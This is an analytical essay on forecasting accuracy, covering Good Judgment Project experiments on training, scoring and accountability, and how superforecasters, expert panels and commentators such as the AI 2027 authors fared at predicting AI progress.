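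The course didn't help on every question. In September 2011 the researchers asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, about the score for a steady forecast of 15%, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who averaged 1.31. This was only one of 199 questions, so it is weak evidence against forecasting.

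Moore and colleagues can't say which parts of the course or the teamwork helped. They suspect that the teams worked because their members were strangers whose only purpose was accuracy and who didn't need to get along or impress each other. Coworkers at an AI company and a commentator among admirers on social media are in a very different position.

These experiments are the strongest causal evidence in the field, but they tested the effects of teaching and teamwork. All four groups in the table knew the project would score them.

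### Whether being scored makes people think harder

Even the people who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with 12 for Tetlock's experts and an average of 9 in a review of earlier studies. Moore and colleagues also found that forecasters were well calibrated before they had received much feedback. We would expect this if the prospect of a score makes people more careful, which is the effect of discipline.

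There are two other explanations for the apparent benefit of being scored. One is selection, since the tournament's forecasters were unusually keen volunteers. About a quarter had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on the questions for very little money. The other is that the questions were different. Tetlock's experts were only about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their own fields, which are the questions most like the tournament's. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore come from asking generalists about the next few months instead of specialists about the next decade.

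In the tournament's fourth year, the researchers compared scored forecasters with a group that received no feedback. They averaged each group's forecasts on 135 questions. The unscored group's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.41, against 0.28 for a group held accountable for its accuracy. The gap is large, but the researchers warned that the groups were not well matched, because they had not assigned people to the unscored group at random and had given it no training. The lack of training probably explains little, since the average forecasts of trained and untrained groups elsewhere in the experiment were almost equally good. Differences in who joined each group could explain much more.

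This is the nearest thing to a direct test of scoring, and it suggests a benefit without establishing one.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

The rest of the fourth-year experiment was properly randomised and compared three ways of holding forecasters accountable. One group was accountable for its results and received Brier scores. A second was accountable for its reasoning. Other trained forecasters rated its members' written explanations, and the researchers gave members credit for habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often. For the third group, results and reasoning each counted for half. All three groups learned how the questions had turned out.

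The average forecast of the results group scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the reasoning group. Among individuals, the gap between the results and reasoning groups was only about 0.02. People in these two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the results group was more accurate on later ones.

This is the best sign in the tournament that people learn from their scores. If the results group had just cared more about accuracy throughout, it should have led from the start. But a growing difference in effort could produce the same pattern, because people whose accuracy doesn't count may gradually stop working on it.

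Forecasters who answered for their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters who read these explanations changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the results group. The changes were improvements in 85% of cases, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Grading people on their reasoning thus made them slightly worse forecasters but more useful to their readers. A commentator with a mediocre Brier score may still be worth reading for the arguments, although the experiment's readers were trained forecasters who had their own scores to protect.

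*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis supervised by Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always changes how people make decisions, but not always for the better. One danger is that people adopt the views of whoever they answer to. Brier scoring avoids this danger because it depends only on forecasts and outcomes, but AI commentators also answer to subscribers, investors or employers, whose views they may adopt.

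### How much forecasters learn from feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who became well calibrated through feedback. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. Mellers and colleagues note that expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get clear and repeated feedback, are well calibrated too. But all three groups forecast events that repeat under fairly stable conditions, so feedback may explain only part of their calibration.

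Laboratory studies have tested feedback more directly. In 1980, as Moore and colleagues describe, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of instruction in calibration followed by 22 one-hour sessions. In 2000, Eric Stone and Ryan Opel used six two-hour sessions. Both studies found some improvement, but it faded with time and carried over only partly to other kinds of task. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that almost all the learning came after the first round of feedback.

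The tournament provides only weak evidence that forecasters learned. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 2.0 points in the first month of the first year and by 0.3 points in the last month of the third, but the questions had changed in between, so the drop may not reflect learning. When Moore and colleagues compared people with one, two and three years of experience, they found no significant difference in calibration. In the fourth year, returning forecasters' Brier scores were not significantly better than those of new forecasters. Even if the results group learned something that season, earlier groups don't seem to have retained much learning from one year to the next.

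Moore and colleagues suggest, partly on the basis of Brier scores, that the forecasters rivalled meteorologists. The forecasters' scores averaged 0.14 in the last week of a question, close to the 0.13 of a well-known set of next-day rain forecasts. This comparison is weak because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and a week before a deadline it is often fairly obvious whether a prime minister will resign by then. The calibration results are better evidence for their claim.

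If people learn most from the first look at their own record, a commentator who has never been scored might gain a lot from one scorecard and much less from the tenth. This is a guess based on laboratory tasks.

### Changing a forecast in small steps

Tournament forecasters could revise their answers at any time, and the project scored them for every day a question was open. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used these revisions to study how good forecasters change their minds, with data from 515 people working alone across 481 questions. The average person made one forecast and one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points.

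Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, rare ones. The researchers measured revision habits on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so these scores don't just reflect easy questions that needed little revising. Most of the 0.140 gap came from discrimination, and only 0.021 came from the first group's better calibration.

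Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone had changed their forecasts by 30% less, accuracy got up to 4% worse. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so small revisions are a sign of skill and probably not a cause of it.

Frequent revision is more promising as a cause of accuracy. People who revised often started with forecasts no better than others' but ended with much better ones. They also followed more links to news stories, so the benefit presumably came from new information. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to revise more often, and people who check the news about a question may differ in other ways. People who often re-entered the same probability were slightly less accurate.

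AI commentators who publish annual predictions usually leave them unchanged until someone grades them a year later. Cotra decided within weeks that her software forecasts for 2026 were too conservative. Daily scoring would have rewarded her for changing the numbers then, but a single year-end grade of the original list would not.

### Superforecasters and the value of a record

After the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of its twelve groups, called them superforecasters, and put them into five elite teams. In the middle of the second year's questions, the elite teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary teams with training. In the last week of a question, the elite teams scored 0.07 and the ordinary teams 0.16.

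*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept up their high accuracy two years in a row. We would have expected them to fall back towards the average, because some of their first-year success must have been luck.

Skill explains much of this. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which analysed 743 of the project's forecasters over two years, found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent, and that people with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness did better. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between forecasters' scores on two random halves of the questions. With that correlation, a group with a large lead on one half should keep about three quarters of it on the other.

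The superforecasters did better than that, so their new circumstances probably helped. They had a flattering title and talented teammates, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project didn't separate the effect of the title from the effect of talent. That would have required telling some average forecasters that they were superforecasters and putting them in elite teams too.

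The name "superforecaster" also suggests a sharper division than there was. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) complained that Tetlock's paper just takes the top sixty people and declares them superforecasters. The person ranked sixty-first was presumably almost as good.

This is still the tournament's most useful result for readers, because they can use a long enough track record to identify people who will go on being accurate, whether or not keeping the record improved them. The record has to cover similar questions, though, and the superforecasters' later record on AI was much less impressive.

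### When a prize rewards exaggeration

The Brier score stops rewarding honesty when people care only about coming first.

Suppose a hundred people forecast the same ten independent claims, and all of them know each claim has an 80% chance of being true. The person with the best Brier score wins a prize, and ties are broken at random. If everyone forecasts 80%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning.

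Now suppose that one of them says 95% for every claim. When people give the same probability throughout, the best score goes to whoever is closest to the share of claims that came true. She therefore beats the others if more than 87.5% come true, which means nine or ten out of ten. The probability of that is

$$10(0.8)^9(0.2) + (0.8)^{10} \approx 0.38$$

She is now 38 times as likely to win the prize, even though her expected Brier score is worse than everyone else's. If 80% and 95% are the only two options, exaggerating continues to improve a person's chance of winning until about 38 of the hundred people are doing it. People who deliberately overstated the odds will then win 38% of contests.

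Exaggerating is less likely to win when there are more claims, but it still can. With a hundred claims, her chance of winning by saying 95% falls to about 2.5%. If she exaggerates less and says 85%, it is still about 27%.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest will spread their forecasts too far apart, because a correct forecast earns little when many others have made it too. Jens Witkowski and colleagues later designed a contest that removes the problem. A lottery awards one point for each event, with better odds for forecasters who have better scores, and the person with the most points wins. Each person has the best chance of winning by forecasting honestly.

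The Good Judgment Project mostly avoided this problem by paying people to take part rather than to win. But it still had leaderboards and a title for the top 2%, and there are hints that some forecasters gambled. Forecasters who said they were 100% certain were right only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. The 100% forecasts were least accurate when people made them early in a question's life, which Moore and colleagues compare to a baseball player "swinging for the fences". Ordinary overconfidence would look much the same, and Mellers and colleagues attribute this pattern to forecasters who never went back to update.

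AI commentary has more of the features that encourage gambling on bold predictions than forecasting tournaments do. There are thousands of commentators, most make only a few checkable claims, and one striking success can bring years of attention. If a site ranked them all and publicised only the winner, that person would probably be bold and lucky. Showing how every commentator's stated probabilities compare with the results would give them much less reason to exaggerate.

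### From volunteers to commentators

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, call tournaments "level-playing-field competitions". Forecasters don't write their own questions, and the same rules apply to everyone. The intelligence agency left out questions about events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so forecasters could not build up a good score from safe claims the way commentators who choose their own questions can.

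Even the volunteers had some choice over which questions to answer, and the average person answered 65 of the 344 that closed in the first three years. On the leaderboard, the project gave people who skipped a question a typical score for their group, so they had reason to answer only if they expected to do better. In its analyses of accuracy, it compared each person with others on the same question. A scorekeeper could make the same comparison among AI commentators whenever enough of them have forecast the same thing. This would favour people who knew something that others didn't, and give almost no credit for saying the obvious.

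Motives are harder to correct for. The volunteers appeared on leaderboards under user names and, as Moore and colleagues put it, had "less to gain from grandiose claims and bold assertions" than experts in the media. They also had little personal interest in most of the answers, such as who leads Zimbabwe, whereas many AI commentators have staked a career or a fortune on how fast AI will progress.

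Some commentators know much more about their subject than the volunteers did, which may give them an advantage. An AI executive may have seen results from a system that outsiders won't hear about for months. But the evidence on experts suggests that this knowledge will help less than they expect. In the tournament, people who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate on it. Tetlock's experts were most overconfident when making long-term forecasts in their own fields, the kind of forecast AI executives are most often asked for.

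The benefits of training seem most likely to carry over to AI commentators, because the course corrected general mistakes in reasoning and took less than an hour. The effect of scores is less certain, since AI commentators would get them later and on fewer questions. The commentators most like the volunteers are those who answer other people's questions about the next few months and soon see the results. Someone who grades an annual list of their own predictions resembles the volunteers much less, and an executive who says "plausible" on a livestream resembles them even less.

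## How scored panels did on AI progress

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on political questions, where things often stay as they are, but AI has changed much faster than governments do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It is the largest comparison so far of how the two groups forecast threats to humanity.

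### The Persuasion Tournament

The participants forecast and debated in four stages over four months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about how well AI would do on hard tests, and it did much better on all four than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

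| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

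Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A likely reason is that the superforecasters generally expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate in other fields, such as climate technology. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups were also far too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, but the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'.

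Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This gap can't show that years of being scored had made the superforecasters more accurate, because the institute had picked them for their accuracy and the experts for their knowledge.

Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change, but not enough to beat the trend. A median cancels errors that people make in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, and most of them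 were too cautious about AI.

Debate didn't reliably remove shared errors either. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run (the computation that produces a new AI system) in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra, in a 2023 post for Planned Obsolescence, expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details commented that the experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion.

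The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters disagree about whether AI threatens humanity about as much as everyone else does. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

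### An earlier surprise on the same benchmarks

The tournament's participants had some warning about MATH and MMLU. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on both by June 2022. MATH was new, and the best system at its launch had solved about 7% of the problems. Its creators had written that scores were rising very slowly as AI systems got larger, and that substantial progress would need new algorithms.

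The superforecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did, although he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues.

He tried again in mid-2022, forecasting the scores for July 2023. The true result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle of the range he had thought likely. This is what we would expect if he had learned from his public miss, but it is only two forecasts by one person, on two benchmarks that tend to rise together.

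### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Their median answers can be graded, though the respondents are not competing for a score. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what AI had done by early 2023.

The forecasts of the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 looked very good. For each of 32 milestones, they gave a date by which AI was as likely as not to reach it. Of the 12 dates that Alexander could grade as early or late, six were too early and six too late. Their date for AI writing a good high school history essay was 2023, the same year Alexander credited AI with doing so. They also gave a 90% range for each milestone, and only one outcome fell outside its range, because AI still hadn't beaten the best human players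 of the video game Angry Birds.

In 2022 about 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey, answered the same questions and did badly. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey. A poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about things AI could already do. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, reached five further milestones at once, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Their discrimination was also poor, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the milestones.

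The change from 2016 to 2022 is suspiciously large for a profession that had learned a lot about AI in between. Alexander suspects that the good result in 2016 was partly luck. Whenever they are asked, people may give a similar wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had had firm dates in mind, and it would have moved six years if they had only had a typical wait in mind.

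The wording of a question also changed the answers by decades. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace's team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. Sarma and colleagues warn about framing effects in such surveys, and add that researchers optimistic about the field may be more likely to respond.

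Later surveys gave earlier dates for such machines, but not for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a survey that asked again in December 2024, after another year of rapid progress. The median was then slightly later, at about 2054, according to Todd.

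In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium problems a reason to panic. He complains that people now say they never doubted AI could do it, and choose some new feat as the real test. AI Impacts published its respondents' dates in advance, so nobody can now claim on their behalf that they never doubted AI, or substitute a new test for them.

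If a researcher gave the solution the same chance each year until it came, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. One surprise of that size wouldn't show that the researcher was badly calibrated. The 2022 survey is stronger evidence against the researchers, because nearly every milestone that had been reached fell outside their predicted ranges.

### The survey for 2025

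At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part, among whom Cotra came third. Most were early in their AI careers or came from outside the field, and half expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030. The participants were among the people most likely to overestimate AI.

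| Question | Level when forecasters answered | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
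| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were very close to the actual results. But AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 system while AI Digest was still collecting answers. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% meant a twentyfold increase if made before the announcement but less than a doubling if made afterwards. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one system on five of the seven tasks, and untested systems might have done better.

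Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters thought the tasks were too hard and ignored the trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about good scores, since skill at hacking might bring unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Some forecasters reasoned that scores already above 70% would soon reach the benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI found that reasoning sound and wasn't sure why scores stopped near 81%.

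The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and a better one would have been about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so with the better figure they might have forecast up to $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even people who expected unusually fast AI progress underestimated how much customers would spend on AI.

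The forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

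People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. People with very different views about the next decade can therefore correctly forecast next year's test scores, as was also true in the earlier Persuasion Tournament.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious effort in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public arguments about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". To get such forecasts, they are questioning the same 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere every month for three years, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The results should eventually show who was right and whether the same people are right consistently. Few questions have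 reached their deadlines so far, but AI progress has already exceeded several of the forecasts.

In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. A commenter pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of 15, two more than earlier systems had collectively solved, so it probably exaggerated the jump in ability. The experts had disagreed a lot, as had the superforecasters, a quarter of whom predicted at least 60% by 2030.

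AI improved even faster in mathematics. Todd, a panelist, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists also underestimated, by a smaller amount, the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025, forecasting 4% when the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

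The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The question has now resolved yes, so the Brier score is 0.16 for a 60% forecast, at most 0.04 for the most confident quarter and at least 0.49 for the least confident. These scores make all the forecasts look better than they were, because the deadline was 14 years away. An expert who spread a 60% chance evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about 7% to a solution by September 2026, not much better than the 4% implied by the AI Impacts median of 2054. The panel looked far more optimistic than the AI Impacts respondents, but most of its members would have been nearly as surprised by the date.

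The difference between the two groups is also poor evidence that being scored makes experts more accurate, because the institute chose its experts carefully, and they answered later, on a question whose criteria AI could meet just by helping.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists rated the effect on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a typical "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

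These revisions are small for people who had just seen AI reach several milestones years earlier than they had forecast. Small revisions may be sensible, because a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect on society. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They have since revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts, and on some questions they now expect faster progress. For example, they think AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts say 2030. This could mean that people who care about their scores learn more from their misses, but the superforecasters also had more to correct.

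In the institute's post, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely, so the experts' answer implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. Despite the post's title, these dates are not revisions, because the post doesn't compare them with earlier answers to the same question.

AGI here means whatever a majority of the panel will agree meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, so each forecaster is partly predicting what other forecasters will decide. Such questions are easy to misreport. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that it had misdescribed the answers to one, and the institute revised both the post and the report.

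### Why so many forecasts were too low

The tournament course taught forecasters to start from how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections, but it is less clear what counts as similar to a new kind of AI system. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 24 years, so about 30 years would be a reasonable guess for when AI would solve another if AI only added a little to the human rate. The human rate was barely relevant once AI could attempt thousands of problems by itself.

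Another mistake was to expect scores to rise by a fixed amount when they were multiplying. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale (where each doubling takes up the same distance), a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% two years after the start, while one who doubles the score every six months will expect 32%. Doubling has to fail eventually because no score can exceed 100%, and forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high partly because progress slowed near the top. But scores on a new and difficult benchmark have a lot of room to rise before that happens.

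Many forecasters thought in doublings but still predicted slower progress than occurred, because they doubted that a recent acceleration would last. Progress on broad measures of capability sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would continue, and Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show the same hesitation. The panel used the version that requires success 80% of the time instead of half, which stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Growth from a starting value $h_0$ that doubles every $d$ months gives, after $t$ months,

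$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Reaching 3.4 hours in a little over eight months would take a doubling about every seven months. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling every four months, the answer would have been about 6.4 hours, and Todd forecast six. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasters who aren't sure which trend will hold can show this by giving a wide range, but few did. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini reports on his own website that the intervals people gave for future AI progress were overconfident, meaning the truth fell outside them too often. The 2022 AI Impacts respondents made the same mistake. Their median dates might have been excusable if their 90% ranges had included the following year, but the ranges did not.

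### How many tests a fast year provides

Many of these misses, like Cotra's errors about benchmarks in 2025, may come from one misjudgment of the pace of progress. Counting them is therefore not enough to show that forecasters are badly calibrated about AI. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

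The superforecasters' four AI forecasts in the Persuasion Tournament show how much this matters. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance that all of them would happen was, by the superforecasters' own probabilities,

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

or about one in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence of bad calibration. Now suppose that the four outcomes depend entirely on the pace of AI progress, so that any pace fast enough for Olympiad gold is fast enough for the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of gold alone, 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts the same two calculations give one in 500 and one in 12. The truth lies somewhere in between, and nobody knows where.

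More benchmark questions would help less than one might expect. If each pair of errors among $n$ questions has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and forty are worth 1.95. The number never reaches two, however many benchmarks a survey includes.

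Scoring forecasts from different periods and on different subjects helps show whether errors were just bad luck. Superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in 2021–22 and again over the next three years, and the panel underestimated progress in 2025–26. Results from different periods are more independent than results on different benchmarks in the same period, and forecasters had time to adjust between periods, so the third underestimate is harder to attribute to bad luck. However, the 2016 survey's errors were balanced, and the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were good. Alexander also cites a broader record from Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, its forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. The AI forecasts were still useful, and the smaller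 margin may only mean that Metaculus asked harder questions about AI.

The results are fairly good evidence that these panels underestimated AI progress in a period when it sped up, but they provide little evidence about how the same people would do in a slowdown. A forecaster who always expected the fastest trend to continue would have had an excellent record since 2024, but that record couldn't show whether she would notice when the trend ended.

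The list of overtaken forecasts is also biased towards underestimates. If a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, AI may pass it months earlier, but if it is too high, nobody can be sure until the year is over. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high. In October he couldn't yet count it as a miss, but he could already count the two benchmark forecasts that AI had passed.

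## Commentators who publish and grade their own predictions

Researchers wrote the questions that the panels answered. Commentators who grade their own predictions also choose the questions and how hard to make them, so their results depend on how strict they are with themselves. Several have published enough detail for readers to judge how strict they were.

### Measuring a scenario by its pace

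AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published online in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at almost every mental task) by the end of the year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In February 2026, he and a co-author, Eli Lifland, compared the story's first months with what had happened and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

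A pace of 1 means that the world is keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the simplest case,

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the story takes to reach a level}}{\text{time the world takes to reach it}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Progress that took two to three months in the story therefore took about six months in reality, which is between 0.33 and 0.5 times the story's pace. Lifland gave the figure as 0.44 in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, which is also the source of the 0.17 in the table.

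| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A typical run of the authors' model | Very close to it | 1.04 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
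| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate that proved too high | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it started | 0.17 |

Against the graph that the authors originally published, which contained an error, the pace of the time horizon was only 0.66.

The reviewer at Second Thoughts called the speed-up in the bottom row the most important part of the forecast and pointed out how far behind it was. Kokotajlo replied that it had been rising about as fast as he expected, but that he had overestimated the starting point because METR's experiment with open-source programmers had not yet come out when he wrote the scenario. The reviewer then corrected his post. Kokotajlo's explanation is fair, but misjudging what AI could do in April 2025 is still an error about capabilities,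 and arguably a worse one than misjudging the future.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was a less central sign of progress. They chose this method after seeing the results, but it gave a less flattering figure than equal weighting.

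By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. By then it had stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which excluded its miss on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped computing predictions for late 2025, so the net effect is unclear. Dropping old results makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a track record has to include them.

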